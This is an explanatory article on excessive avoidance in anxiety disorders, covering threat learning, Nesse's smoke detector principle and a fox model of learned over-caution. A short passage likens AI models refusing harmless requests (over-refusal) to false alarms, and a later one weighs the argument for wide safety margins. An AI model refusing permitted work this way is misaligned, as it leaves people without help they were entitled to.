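# Excessive avoidance in anxiety disorders and over-cautious AI: what it costs to give threat too much priority

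## Anxiety, avoidance and two ways to misjudge danger

Anxiety disorders are mental disorders in which fear and anxiety are out of proportion to the danger, persist for months or years, and disrupt ordinary life. Most people with an anxiety disorder avoid what they fear. Avoidance means acting, or holding back, to prevent an expected harm. Much of it is sensible, as when a driver stays off an icy road, but it can also do far more harm than it prevents.

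Suppose an office worker has a panic attack in a lift. Her heart pounds, she feels dizzy and short of breath, and she thinks she is losing control. Afterwards she takes the stairs, which at first adds a few minutes to her day. A year later she turns down a better job because the office is on the tenth floor. Her refusal is an example of costly avoidance, which means avoidance that gives up a reward the person could have had.

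Her choice depends on her threat estimate and her harm weight. The threat estimate is how likely she thinks the harm is, in this case another attack. The harm weight is how much an attack counts against the reward on offer, in this case the job. The harm weight and the reward together set her response threshold, the probability of danger above which she responds defensively. If her threat estimate is above that threshold, she stays out of the lift.

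### The disorders and how common they are

Fear is a response to a danger that is present or about to arrive, while anxiety is the anticipation of a danger that may come. Both help animals survive. In *Modeling Trait Anxiety* (2017), Raymond, Steele and Seriès describe how rats stop what they are doing and assess the risk when they smell a cat, but run for their burrows or freeze when they encounter one. Anxiety has drawbacks even when the danger is real. Human volunteers who know that an electric shock may come at any moment get better at detecting threats but worse at tasks that contain emotional distractions.

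*Anxiety disorders* (Penninx, Pine and colleagues, 2021) describes seven disorders using the criteria of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11.

| Disorder | What the person fears | What the person does | Minimum duration | Median age of onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective mutism | Speaking in certain social situations | Stays silent there, despite being able to speak | 1 month | Under 5 |
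| Separation anxiety | Losing or leaving an attachment figure | Resists leaving that person | 1 month in children, 6 in adults | About 6 |
| Specific phobia | A particular object or situation | Avoids it | 6 months | About 8 |
| Social anxiety disorder | Scrutiny or negative judgement | Avoids social situations | 6 months | About 13 |
| Agoraphobia | Leaving home, crowds, transport, open or closed public places | Avoids those places | 6 months | About 20 |
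| Panic disorder | Further panic attacks | Changes habits because of the attacks | 1 month | About 25 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | Many everyday events and problems | Worries uncontrollably | 6 months | About 30 |

Nearly every entry in the table involves avoidance or something close to it. Generalized anxiety disorder is the apparent exception because its criteria name no particular thing that the person avoids. But some clinical theories treat worry as a kind of mental avoidance, in which the person keeps planning how to escape a distant or imagined threat.

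The same avoidance can also occur in different disorders. Someone who stays away from parties may fear other people's judgement, a panic attack, being trapped, or being apart from a parent, and each fear points to a different diagnosis. Barnhill (2026), in *Overview of Anxiety Disorders*, therefore advises clinicians to ask which situations bring on the anxiety, which thoughts go with it, and which avoidance strategies the patient uses. The office worker might have a specific phobia if she fears lifts themselves, or agoraphobia if she fears enclosed public places in general. Her one attack is not panic disorder, which requires recurrent and unexpected attacks.

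Clinicians diagnose an anxiety disorder by judging severity, duration, distress and impairment, because no blood test or brain scan can distinguish it from normal anxiety. Penninx and colleagues concede that the boundary is often ill-defined, partly because impairment depends on circumstances as well as on the fear. A person with a strong fear of snakes who never meets one generally needs no treatment. The office worker might never see a doctor about her fear of lifts if every job she wanted were on the ground floor.

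Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which follows a psychological trauma, and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people perform repetitive rituals to deal with their fears, used to count as anxiety disorders. Current diagnostic manuals class them separately, but researchers still study them alongside the anxiety disorders. For example, *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) reviews work on combat veterans with PTSD symptoms and on people with obsessive-compulsive symptoms. A finding about "anxiety" may therefore be based partly on people who would not receive an anxiety diagnosis today.

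The latest global figures come from the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study. In *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023*, the GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators (2026) estimate that 470 million people had an anxiety disorder in 2023 (uncertainty interval 361 to 597 million). About 288 million of them were female. The collaborators measure burden by multiplying the number of cases at each level of severity by a disability weight between 0 (no health loss) and 1 (death). By this measure, people lost an estimated 55.4 million healthy years of life to anxiety disorders in 2023, or 2.0% of the total from all causes. Anxiety disorders ranked 11th among 304 diseases and injuries, and second when only disability is counted.

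Most of the surveys behind these figures used DSM-IV-TR, an older edition of the American diagnostic manual, so the count may include people with PTSD and OCD. The trend is also uncertain. The age-standardized rate rose by 65% between 1990 and 2023, but the interval around that figure runs from 18% to 126%, and about four-fifths of the rise came after 2019, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021, Penninx and colleagues found no good evidence of an increase over the previous two decades. Only 27.6% of people who need treatment receive any, according to the World Health Organization's *Anxiety disorders* (2025).

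### False alarms and misses

There are two ways to misjudge danger. A false alarm is a defensive response when there is no danger, as when the office worker climbs ten flights of stairs although the lift ride would have been uneventful. A miss is a failure to respond defensively when there is danger, as when she steps into a lift that is about to jam between floors.

Nobody with imperfect information can eliminate both misses and false alarms. Lowering the threshold for responding reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does, so a large number of false alarms does not by itself show that anything is wrong. A smoke alarm that sounds at burnt toast may still be worth having. Raymond and colleagues make the related point that no objective rule determines when anxiety is appropriate. People become anxious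 based on what they have learned about danger over a lifetime, and two people with different histories may both be responding reasonably.

A miss is also easier to notice than a false alarm, because the person experiences the harm. She often learns nothing from a false alarm, since someone who took the stairs never finds out what would have happened in the lift. A series of false alarms can even look like successes, because she kept away and no attack came.

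AI language models (programs that answer written requests) can make similar errors. Developers train them to refuse requests that could help someone do harm. When a model refuses a harmless request, the error is called over-refusal and corresponds to a false alarm. When it fulfils a request it should have refused, the error is called harmful compliance and corresponds to a miss.

### How people learn what is dangerous

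Psychologists use Pavlovian conditioning to study how people learn to fear things. In a typical experiment, a volunteer repeatedly sees two shapes on a screen. A mild electric shock often follows one shape, the threat cue (usually written CS+ in research papers), and never follows the other, the safety cue (CS−). The volunteer soon starts to sweat slightly at the threat cue alone, which the experimenter can measure as a change in the skin's electrical conductance. A healthy response to the safety cue matters as much as the response to the threat cue, because someone who responds strongly to both has learned that the laboratory is dangerous but not which shape signals the shock.

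The standard account of this learning comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent (a person, an animal or a program) adjusts its behavior to gain reward and avoid punishment. The agent attaches to each situation a value, which is a prediction of how good or bad the outcome will be. When the outcome arrives, the agent compares it with the prediction. The difference is the prediction error, and the agent uses part of it to correct the prediction:

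new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience moves the prediction. Suppose a shock counts as −1, no shock as 0, and the learning rate is 0.3. A cue's value starts at 0 and falls to −0.3 after one shock, −0.51 after two and about −0.66 after three. Each shock surprises the agent less than the one before, so each correction is smaller. If the shocks then stop, the value climbs back to −0.46 after one safe trial and −0.32 after two. Psychologists call this decline in fear "extinction".

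Yamamori and Robinson report good support for the general scheme. Skin conductance tracks the values that such models predict, and brain imaging shows signals that resemble prediction errors. But models fit human behavior better than the simplest version does if their learning rate rises after a run of large errors, a sensible adjustment when the world seems to have changed. The simplest version also does not easily explain why fear sometimes comes back after extinction. The prevailing theory is that extinction leaves the old association in place and adds a competing one, "this cue is safe".

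An agent can learn values for actions in the same way, such as the value of pressing a button when a certain shape appears. The two kinds of value can conflict. People tend to withdraw or hold still in a situation that predicts harm, whatever that would achieve, and this tendency is called Pavlovian bias. The office worker may have concluded that she should take the lift and still be unable to step through the doors. Her avoidance is then weak evidence of her considered view of the risk.

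Learning about one cue also spreads to others. An office worker who panicked in one lift will probably be uneasy in a similar lift, less so in a roomy glass one, and perhaps not at all in a corridor. A generalization gradient is a curve showing how her response changes with a place's resemblance to the original lift. Some spread is necessary because no two situations are identical, and an animal that feared only the snake that bit it would be unprotected from other snakes. Overgeneralization is responding to harmless cues more strongly than their resemblance to a learned threat warrants.

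### Four questions about excessive avoidance

The office worker may give harm too much priority, but several other mistakes would also lead her to refuse the job. Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose the job is worth 10 units to her, a panic attack would reasonably count as a loss of 20 units, and the true chance of an attack in the new lift is 10%. The expected harm is 10% of 20, which is 2. Since 2 is less than 10, she should accept.

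*Is the threat estimate too high?* If she puts the chance of an attack at 60%, the expected harm becomes 12 and she refuses. Her refusal is reasonable given that belief, so the belief needs correcting. There is evidence for roughly this kind of pessimism. Yamamori and Robinson describe a task in which volunteers learned to press one key for a small circle and another for a large circle, with a bigger reward for one of the two. When a medium-sized circle appeared, people with clinical anxiety or depression were less likely than healthy volunteers to press the key for the bigger reward. However, the worse outcome was only a smaller reward, so the result concerns general pessimism more than the expectation of harm.

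*Is the harm weight too high?* Now suppose her estimate of 10% is correct, but she counts an attack as 120 instead of 20. The expected harm is again 12, and again she refuses. The heavier weight lowers her response threshold from 50% to about 8%. Telling her that attacks are unlikely would not help, because she already knows. An observer who saw only the refusal could not distinguish this case from the previous one. Researchers face the same ambiguity. Anxious people tend to prefer a small certain reward to a gamble on a larger one, which Yamamori and Robinson say can be read as giving too much weight to the probability of a bad result. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary probability and harm independently, or ask people what they expect. Treatment often addresses both at once. Cognitive-behavioral therapy, as Barnhill describes it, starts from the idea that patients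 overestimate the danger and underestimate their ability to deal with it.

*Does fear spread too widely?* Perhaps the lift where she had the attack was hot, cramped and unreliable, and 60% is a fair estimate for it. Her mistake is to apply that figure to the lift in the new building, which is large and modern. Her threat estimate for the new lift is again too high, but the cause and the remedy are different. She needs a way to tell the two lifts apart, and doesn't need to become less afraid of the old one.

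*Can experience correct the mistake?* This question concerns why the avoidance lasts, while the other three concern how it arises. Suppose that 60% was accurate in the weeks after the attack, when she was still on edge, and that the chance has since fallen to 10%. She would learn this from a few rides. But she takes the stairs, so she has no outcome to compare with her prediction, and without a prediction error her estimate stays where it was a year ago. A mistake of any of the other kinds could last for the same reason.

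Even a person who goes back may learn unevenly from good and bad experiences. A meta-analysis that Yamamori and Robinson cite, covering 27 studies and more than 3,000 participants, found that people with anxiety or depression learned faster from punishment and slower from reward than healthy people. The analysis pooled the two conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the people with anxiety. If the pattern holds for anxiety, one bad ride would undo the effect of several good ones.

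Raymond and colleagues argue that frequent anxiety is unlikely to have the same cause in everyone, because judging danger depends on memory, perception, attention and learning, and any of these can go wrong. Barnhill notes that behavioral inhibition, a partly inherited, wary temperament that appears in childhood, is associated with a higher risk of anxiety disorders in adolescence.

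## The smoke detector calculation

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has argued since the 1990s that healthy defenses such as panic, vomiting, coughing and pain should produce many false alarms. He thinks natural selection set them the way a manufacturer sets a smoke detector, to go off too often, because a missed fire does so much more harm than a needless alarm. He calls this the smoke detector principle. Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his own calculations, which showed false alarms vastly outnumbering responses to real danger.

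### When a response is worth its cost

Suppose an animal hears a noise and must either flee or stay. Let *p* be the probability that a predator made the noise, *C* the cost of fleeing, and *H* the harm that fleeing prevents. Fleeing costs *C* whether or not a predator is there. Staying costs nothing if there is no predator and *H* if there is one, which averages out at *p* × *H*. The animal should therefore flee when

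*C* < *p* × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

The ratio *C*/*H* is the response threshold. The office worker's threshold of 50% came from the same rule.

Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), applies the rule to panic. He supposes that a panicked flight uses 300 kilocalories and that an attack on an animal that stays put does damage equivalent to 300,000. Fleeing is then worthwhile once the chance of an attack reaches 1 in 1,000. An animal that flees from noises carrying exactly that risk will, on average, flee 999 times from nothing for every time it escapes a predator, and still be doing the best it can. It can do this without calculating, as long as its nervous system reacts more readily when the signs of danger are stronger.

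In *The smoke detector principle*, a later and shorter statement of the argument, Nesse (2018) assumes that fleeing uses 100 calories and that failing to flee from a real threat does harm equivalent to 10,000. The animal should therefore flee when the chance of a threat is above a threshold of 1%. He concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but that figure holds only for noises right at the threshold. The animal also flees from much louder noises, which are more often real threats, so the overall share of false alarms is lower than 99%.

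*H* is the harm that the response prevents, which may be less than the whole harm. *What's Your Law?* (Nesse, 2004) gives the general version, which compares the expected harm with and without the defense. A less effective defense is worth using only when the threat is more likely. If fleeing only reduced the damage from 300,000 kilocalories to 200,000, *H* would be 100,000 and the threshold would triple to 3 in 1,000.

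Some defenses, such as fever, coughing and the milder forms of anxiety, come in degrees. The best level is the point where a little more defense would do as much harm as it prevented. Bodies don't hit that level exactly, so they should err on the side where mistakes do less harm. That usually means too much defense, but Nesse gives exceptions. A fever that climbs too high can cause seizures, and severe diarrhea can kill through dehydration.

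### One example in full

Suppose that 1% of an animal's encounters are dangerous. Each encounter produces a cue, such as a noise of a certain loudness. Cues from safe encounters follow a bell curve centered on 0, and cues from dangerous encounters follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no cue shows for certain whether an encounter is dangerous. Responding does the animal 1 unit of harm and fully prevents the 200 units that a dangerous encounter would otherwise do. The threshold for responding is therefore a 1/200, or 0.5%, probability of danger.

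The next step is to find the cue at which the probability of danger reaches 0.5%. At a cue of strength *x*, the dangerous curve is e^(2*x* − 2) times as high as the safe one. Before the animal hears anything, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives the odds after it hears the cue. A probability of 0.5% is the same as odds of 1 to 199, so the cut-off satisfies

e^(2*x* − 2) / 99 = 1/199, which gives *x* ≈ 0.65.

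An animal using this cut-off responds to 91% of dangerous encounters and 26% of safe ones. In 10,000 encounters, 100 dangerous and 9,900 safe, it responds correctly about 91 times and falsely about 2,550 times, or 28 false alarms for every correct response. (For cues exactly at the cut-off, the ratio is 199 to 1.) Each of the 2,641 responses carries a loss of 1, and each of the nine or so misses a loss of 200, so the average loss is about 0.44 per encounter. The average would be 2.00 if the animal never responded and 1.00 if it always did. The best available rule therefore produces less than half the loss of either policy, even though 28 of every 29 responses are false alarms.

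Now suppose the animal misjudges the harm by a factor of ten. The true harm is still 200, but the animal sets its threshold as if it were 20 or 2,000.

| Harm the animal assumes | Response threshold | Cut-off on the cue scale | False alarms per 10,000 encounters | True alarms | Misses | Average cost per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1.83 | 336 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 0.90 |
| 200 (correct) | 0.5% | 0.65 | 2,550 | 91.1 | 8.9 | 0.44 |
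| 2,000 | 0.05% | −0.50 | 6,855 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

Too much caution raises the average loss by 0.27 over the best rule, and too little raises it by 0.46. Anyone who has to guess *H* therefore has a reason to guess high, and a developer might give this as one argument for building a wide safety margin into an AI system. But the excess caution still loses more than it gains. The over-cautious animal escapes about eight more dangers per 10,000 encounters but has some 4,300 more false alarms. That is more than 500 extra false alarms for each extra danger escaped, when escaping one is worth only 200 false alarms.

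Nesse suspects that some human precautions are also excessive. Many American towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although he estimates the chance that a fire engine will need a given hydrant on a given day at less than 1 in 100,000. He suggests that a town might save more lives by installing parking meters there and giving the money to the fire department.

Better information helps more than any change to the threshold. If cues from dangerous encounters centered on 4 instead of 2, the best rule would produce between three and four false alarms per true alarm, with an expected loss of about 0.07 per encounter. In Nesse's 2005 example, better discrimination reduced the share of responses that were false alarms from 89% to 65%, though he described the benefit as small.

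### Too little fear

Selection can leave an alarm too insensitive as well as too sensitive. Marks and Nesse (1994), in *Fear and Fitness*, compare anxiety with the immune system, which can react too strongly, too weakly or to the wrong thing. They propose that there are also disorders of too little fear, or "hypophobias". They suggest that nobody had formally described these disorders because people who have them don't go to a psychiatrist to complain about it. A grazing deer that rarely looks up eats more, but only until a predator catches it. On islands without predators, many species lost the tendency to flee, and a lot of them died out soon after humans arrived and brought predators with them.

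Pain is the clearest human parallel. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (Nesse and Schulkin, 2019) describes people born unable to feel pain. They die early, and their skin and joints become more and more damaged, partly because they never make the small shifts in position that relieve pressure.

For anxiety, the best-known evidence comes from a group of people born in Britain in one week of March 1946. Lee, Wadsworth and Hotopf (2006), in *The protective role of trait anxiety*, followed 4,070 of them. Trait anxiety is a person's general tendency to be anxious. When the children were 13, their teachers rated each as "not at all", "somewhat" or "very" anxious. Those rated "not at all" anxious died in accidents before the age of 25 at 5.9 times the rate of the others.

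That ratio is based on only 18 deaths. *The risks of unconcern* (Ristvedt, 2024) reports 16 accidental deaths among 2,222 children with low anxiety and 2 among the 1,848 others. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.3 to 25.5. If three of the 16 deaths had fallen in the other group, the ratio would have been roughly 2. Sixteen of the dead were male (15 with low anxiety and 1 with high), and one woman died in each group. When Lee and colleagues used the teachers' ratings from age 15 instead, the ratio was only 1.8. After age 25, the pattern reversed for other causes of death, which were less common among people with low anxiety.

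Lee himself later looked for the effect in a much larger sample and did not find it. In a talk, *Does anxiety keep you safe?*, he reported on 125,923 people from several European cohorts. Those with higher trait anxiety were no less likely to die of injuries by the age of 30, with no sign of a sex difference, and their death rate from all causes was higher. To explain the conflicting results, Lee considered whether the 1946 result was due to chance or whether anxiety once protected people but no longer does.

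Other large studies don't settle the question, partly because they measure different things. *Conditioning on a Collider May or May Not Explain the Relationship*, an analysis of 321,456 people, separates a worried, vulnerable side of neuroticism from the general trait. People who scored higher on worry and vulnerability had lower mortality, while those who scored higher on general neuroticism had higher mortality, at least when the analysis adjusted only for age and sex. In a Finnish survey of 47,326 adolescents, *Health behaviors, health, sociodemographic factors, and school success in adolescence* (2025), girls who reported two or more stress symptoms a day were more than twice as likely to die of an injury later. Stress symptoms are not the same as a cautious temperament, but the result counts against the idea that distress in general keeps people safe. Anxiety can also make people worse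 at a dangerous task. *Do Anxiety Disorders Play a Role in Road Traffic Deaths?* (2026) cites earlier surveys in which anxious drivers reported exaggerated caution, but also hostile driving and mistakes caused by anxiety.

There is somewhat better evidence that unworried men react slowly to signs of illness. Ristvedt and his colleagues asked 69 patients with rectal cancer how long they had taken to realize that their symptoms might be serious. The third who scored lowest on harm avoidance took a median of 30 weeks, against 9 and 12 weeks for the other two thirds, and the delay was mainly among the men. Scores on a standard anxiety questionnaire did not predict the delay. In a larger study with a different questionnaire, men with low anxiety took 17 weeks and men with high anxiety took 2, but women with high anxiety took 26 weeks and women with low anxiety took 9. Ristvedt found some evidence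 that the anxious women had attributed their symptoms to stress. All these patients estimated the delay from memory, after a diagnosis.

The idea that people can have disorders of too little fear is reasonable in theory, and the pain disorders show that people can die because they lack a defense. But the claim that low anxiety causes fatal accidents is based mostly on 18 deaths in one cohort.

### Cautious action without false beliefs

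Error management theory extends Nesse's reasoning from bodily defenses to human judgment. Its proponents argue that when one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful than another during human evolution, selection favored minds biased towards the less harmful one. Many of the biases psychologists have catalogued would then be useful features. If the theory applies to anxiety, people overestimate danger because doing so helped their ancestors survive.

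McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, reply that cautious behavior doesn't require a biased belief. The animal in the worked example fled from cues that carried a 0.5% risk, and it could have judged that risk correctly. They make the same point with a man who thinks it worth approaching a woman if his chance of success is above 1%. If he correctly believes that the chance is 2%, he will approach every woman he meets, even though 98% of them will turn him down. Similarly, a cough without an infection doesn't mean that the body has misread the evidence, since coughing does little harm compared with disease.

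A moderate imbalance between the two errors is enough to lower the threshold substantially. The threshold is 50% when *H* is twice *C* and 25% when *H* is four times *C*. Raising *H* from 100 times *C* to 1,000 times lowers the threshold by less than one percentage point.

Overestimating a threat makes matters worse if the threshold already allows for a missed threat being more harmful than a false alarm, because the animal then allows for the danger twice. If the animal in the worked example used the correct threshold of 0.5% but overestimated the odds of danger tenfold, its cut-off would be almost identical to that of the animal that overestimated the harm tenfold, and its average loss would again be about 0.71.

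McKay and Efferson accept that biased beliefs could be adaptive, but only if something prevents accurate ones. For example, the brain circuits needed for accurate estimates might use too much energy. An animal that can't accurately judge when an approaching object will arrive is better off expecting it too early than too late. With an accurate estimate, it wouldn't need this bias, because it could start preparing early. Johnson et al. (2013), who defend error management theory, hold that humans did need to evolve biases to behave adaptively. The disagreement is therefore about what limits the brain, and comparing the harm done by each kind of error can't resolve it.

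The office worker's refusal could come from a high threat estimate or a heavy harm weight. McKay and Efferson's model adds a third possibility, that she thinks she is in a situation where one kind of error is worse than the other. Any mixture of the three can produce the same caution, so researchers can't infer her beliefs from her behavior. Behavior can be ambiguous even when both errors are equally bad. In one experiment McKay and Efferson discuss, volunteers predicted hits and misses in a sequence as random as coin tosses, and they tended to predict streaks. They may have held a false belief about the sequence, but every way of guessing did equally well on average, so someone who knew it was random would have had no reason to guess differently. To detect a false belief, an experimenter has to set up payoffs under which people with accurate and inaccurate beliefs would choose differently.

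### Why only some people, and why now

The *C*/*H* rule predicts frequent false alarms in everyone. It doesn't explain why most people live comfortably with theirs while a minority can't leave the house. Marks and Nesse suggest that some anxious people are at one end of a normal range, like very tall people. The worked example gives this some support, since selection would act less strongly against an animal that was ten times too cautious than against one that was ten times too bold, so overly cautious individuals could persist. The example does not show that people with anxiety disorders are at the end of a continuous range.

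Nesse also suggests that the threshold moves with experience, which the basic rule leaves out. An animal that predators have attacked several times probably lives in a dangerous place and should become jumpier. Nesse argues that a panic attack lowers a person's threshold just as a real attack would, which makes another panic attack more likely, which lowers the threshold again. On this account, a drug that blocks panic might both relieve symptoms and give the threshold time to rise. Meacham and Bergstrom argue instead that even ideal learners can become trapped in over-caution once they stop testing whether a cue is dangerous.

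A more serious weakness is that nobody has measured how much harm false alarms and missed threats do. Nesse says he could find no data on how far the signs of real danger overlap with harmless ones, and he admits that the harm from failing to flee is hard to estimate. He also reasons that because people feel so much anxiety, it must do little harm compared with the harm it prevents. This is circular if anxiety's low harm is also supposed to explain why people feel so much of it. *The evolution of personality disorders* (2023), a review, argues that an overactive alarm wastes energy, interferes with everything else an animal has to do, and damages the body in the long run.

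Even an accurate calculation would count only harm to reproduction, because natural selection responds to nothing else. Misery would matter only to the extent that it reduced the number of surviving descendants, so an alarm could be ideal by evolutionary standards and still make its owner wretched. Nesse still thinks doctors can often safely block a defense such as anxiety, since most instances of it are unnecessary, as long as they can anticipate when the patient will need it.

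The losses and risks may also have changed since selection set the threshold. *Evolutionary psychiatry* (2016) makes this point about modern surroundings, where the level of risk is much lower than it was for early humans. In the worked example, suppose that danger falls from 1% of encounters to 0.1% while the cut-off stays at 0.65. The average loss is then about 0.28 per encounter, compared with 0.12 for a readjusted cut-off and 0.20 for never responding at all, so the inherited alarm has become worse than no alarm. Overestimating the harm also becomes worse than underestimating it. An animal that adjusts to the new level of risk loses about 0.28 if it overestimates the harm tenfold, and about 0.17 if it underestimates it tenfold. Whether it is better to be too cautious or too bold therefore depends on how common the danger is.

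Modern life can prevent the experiences that should correct an outdated threshold. Nesse points out that people with agoraphobia can now stay at home for weeks, which few of their ancestors could have done, and that many people who fear snakes live in cities where they almost never see one. Some newer dangers, by contrast, cause too little fear. Marks and Nesse observe that few people fear cars, guns or cigarettes, although they know these kill far more people than snakes and spiders do.

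## The fox model of learned over-caution

The smoke detector calculation assumes that the animal already knows how common danger is. Most animals have to learn this, and often they can learn it only by taking the risk. In 2016, the biologists Meacham and Bergstrom published a model in which this problem makes some animals far too cautious, even though all of them learn from experience as well as possible. They wanted to explain why only a minority of people have anxiety disorders.

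### The fox's problem

A fox comes across one burrow after another. Each contains either a rabbit, which the fox can eat, or a badger, which may injure it. The fox gains 1 unit from a rabbit and loses 1 from a badger. It gains nothing by walking away, but it won't starve because it can find other food.

In a good environment, badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows, and digging earns 0.5 on average. In a bad environment, they occupy three quarters, and digging loses 0.5 on average. The fox spends its whole life in one of the two and doesn't know which. It starts by giving each a probability of 0.5, which is correct because they are equally common. It has a 5% chance of dying at each step, whatever it does, so later meals count for a little less than the next one.

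The fox learns about its environment only by digging. It is three times as likely to find a badger in a bad environment as in a good one, so by Bayes' rule each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad. Each rabbit divides those odds by three.

| Burrow | The fox finds | Odds of a bad environment | Probability of a bad environment | What the fox does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | Digs |
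| 1 | Badger | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | Digs |
| 2 | Rabbit | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | Digs |
| 3 | Badger | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | Digs |
| 4 | Badger | 9 to 1 | 0.9 | Stops for good |

At 0.75 the fox expects to lose 0.25 on the next dig, but it digs anyway because it might learn something useful. It has a 37.5% chance of finding a rabbit, which would bring the fox back to even odds with a good chance of many more rabbits. The possibility of learning this adds about 1.31 to the value of digging. At 0.9 the expected loss is 0.40 and the chance of a rabbit is only 30%. A rabbit would also only bring the fox back to 0.75, so the possibility of learning adds only about 0.30. The fox walks away because this is less than the expected loss.

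The fox then walks past every later burrow because it sees nothing that could change its belief. If the environment is actually good, the fox gives up 0.5 units per burrow over an average of 20 more burrows, or about 10 units in total.

### Why optimal learners go wrong

Meacham and Bergstrom calculated what a population of such foxes would believe after 20 opportunities to dig. In good environments, 11.1% of the foxes wrongly thought the environment was probably bad. In bad environments, only 0.2% wrongly thought it was probably good.

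Over-caution persists because a fox that wrongly thinks its environment is bad stops digging, so it never finds the rabbits that would show it was wrong. A fox that wrongly thinks its environment is good soon learns otherwise, because it keeps digging and runs into badgers.

A fox gives up once badgers outnumber rabbits by two. In a good environment, the chance that badgers ever get one ahead is 1/3, and the chance that they then gain one more is also 1/3, so one fox in nine (11.1%) gives up. In a bad environment, every fox that lives long enough gives up.

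Nine in ten foxes that stop at 0.9 really are in bad environments, so 0.9 is the right probability for each of them to assign given what it has seen. The estimate overstates the threat only for the tenth fox, which has no way of telling that it is the exception.

The table below uses the model's parameters to compare four rules and show whether foxes would do better if they were slower to give up.

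| The fox gives up when badgers outnumber rabbits by | Foxes in good environments that eventually give up | Average lifetime earnings, good environment | Average lifetime earnings, bad environment | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 6.97 | −0.91 | 3.03 |
| 2 (the optimal rule) | 11% | 9.08 | −1.75 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 4% | 9.72 | −2.50 | 3.61 |
| Never gives up | 0% | 10.00 | −10.00 | 0.00 |

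Waiting for a third badger would rescue about two thirds of the trapped foxes and raise earnings in good environments by 0.64. But foxes in bad environments would lose another 0.75, because they too would dig for longer. Natural selection favors the rule with the highest average earnings, so it would keep the rule that traps one fox in nine. Bergstrom and Meacham (2016) argue more generally in *Depression and anxiety* that a strategy evolves as a set of responses to every possible run of experience, and that even the best strategy will behave badly after a misleading run.

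The result depends on how common each environment is. If more than about 54% of environments were good, waiting for a third badger would do better than stopping at two. A species whose surroundings had recently become safer would therefore give up too soon, for the same reason that its inherited alarm would go off too often.

The asymmetry doesn't depend much on the model's other parameters. Meacham and Bergstrom varied how common badgers were in each environment, and in over 93% of the combinations more foxes were wrong in the good environment than in the bad one. When they instead varied the harm from a badger and the length of a fox's life, this was true of every combination. The share of trapped foxes was larger when badgers did more harm and when lives were shorter, since a shorter-lived fox has less time to use what it might learn. The 11.1% can't be used to estimate how common anxiety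 disorders should be, because it depends on the parameters chosen.

### A fox that can listen first

In this first version, the fox has no warning of what is in a burrow, so Meacham and Bergstrom built a second version in which the fox listens at the entrance before deciding whether to dig. Badgers now occupy 20% of burrows in both environments, and the fox loses 19 units if it meets one, so digging is worthwhile only if the chance of a badger is below 5%.

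Rabbits have an average loudness of 0 in both environments. Badgers average 2 in a good environment and 1 in a bad one, where they are harder to tell from rabbits. Individual sounds vary around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fox should dig only when the chance of a badger is below 5%, which means a loudness below 0.81 in a good environment and below 0.11 in a bad one. Between those two values, its decision depends on which environment it thinks it is in. A fox convinced it is in a bad environment passes up about 41% of the rabbits, compared with 5% for a fox that knows it is in a good one.

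A fox can now learn something even when it walks away. For example, a very loud burrow is evidence of a good environment, so no fox stays over-cautious forever. This reduces the asymmetry but doesn't eliminate it. Meacham and Bergstrom found that after 20 steps, 8.8% of foxes in good environments thought the environment was probably bad, while 4.5% of those in bad environments thought it was probably good.

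Listening doesn't solve the problem because of middling noises. A noise of 0.5 is more common in a bad environment, where it may come from a quiet badger, so hearing one raises the odds of a bad environment by about a quarter. If the fox digs and finds a rabbit, the odds return to what they were, because rabbits sound the same everywhere. A cautious fox hears the noise and walks away, so it remains more suspicious than if it had dug and found a rabbit.

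A fox can therefore become too cautious without ever meeting a badger, by hearing an unlucky series of noises. Meacham and Bergstrom speculate that the two routes to over-caution correspond to different kinds of anxiety. They compare a fox that met a badger after a faint noise to a person with PTSD, and a fox that has only heard noises to someone who believes that the world is unpredictable and that trauma could come without warning.

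### The hot stove effect

Organizational researchers Denrell and March had described the same mechanism earlier, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that anyone who repeats what worked and drops what didn't will be biased against options that look worse at first than they are. This bias is strongest against risky options, because they are more likely to start with a bad result, but it also affects new ones. A person or company can therefore seem to dislike risk when it has only learned from a small, unlucky sample.

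Denrell and March also found that learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory weakens the bias. But learning this way makes people stay longer with options that really are bad, which is the same tradeoff the foxes face when they wait for a third badger.

In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), Denrell proves that beliefs end up too negative even if a bad impression makes a person try something less often rather than stop altogether. An office worker who took the lift once a month would collect evidence much more slowly than someone who rode it every day.

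In *Rationally Biased Learning*, De Lara (2017) proves a similar result for a person who must choose between crossing a patch of grass that may hide a snake and making a long detour. The person finds out whether a snake was there only by crossing. The fox knows that the chance of a badger is either 1/4 or 3/4, but here the chance of a snake could be anything. The best strategy changes course at most once. The person crosses until a bad outcome makes the detour the better choice, and takes the detour from then on. A good outcome can never cause the switch, because it makes crossing look better.

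De Lara's main theorem concerns snakes rare enough that someone who knew the true risk would always cross. A person who stops crossing must therefore be overestimating the risk. De Lara suggests that this may be why people give unlikely disasters too much weight, and that the decision of many countries to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 accident in Japan could be an example. That example assumes that the countries had been judging the risk correctly by the theorem's standard, and he doesn't test it. The theorem also covers only harms that are unlikely enough to be worth risking, so it doesn't imply that people who avoid something are usually wrong to do so.

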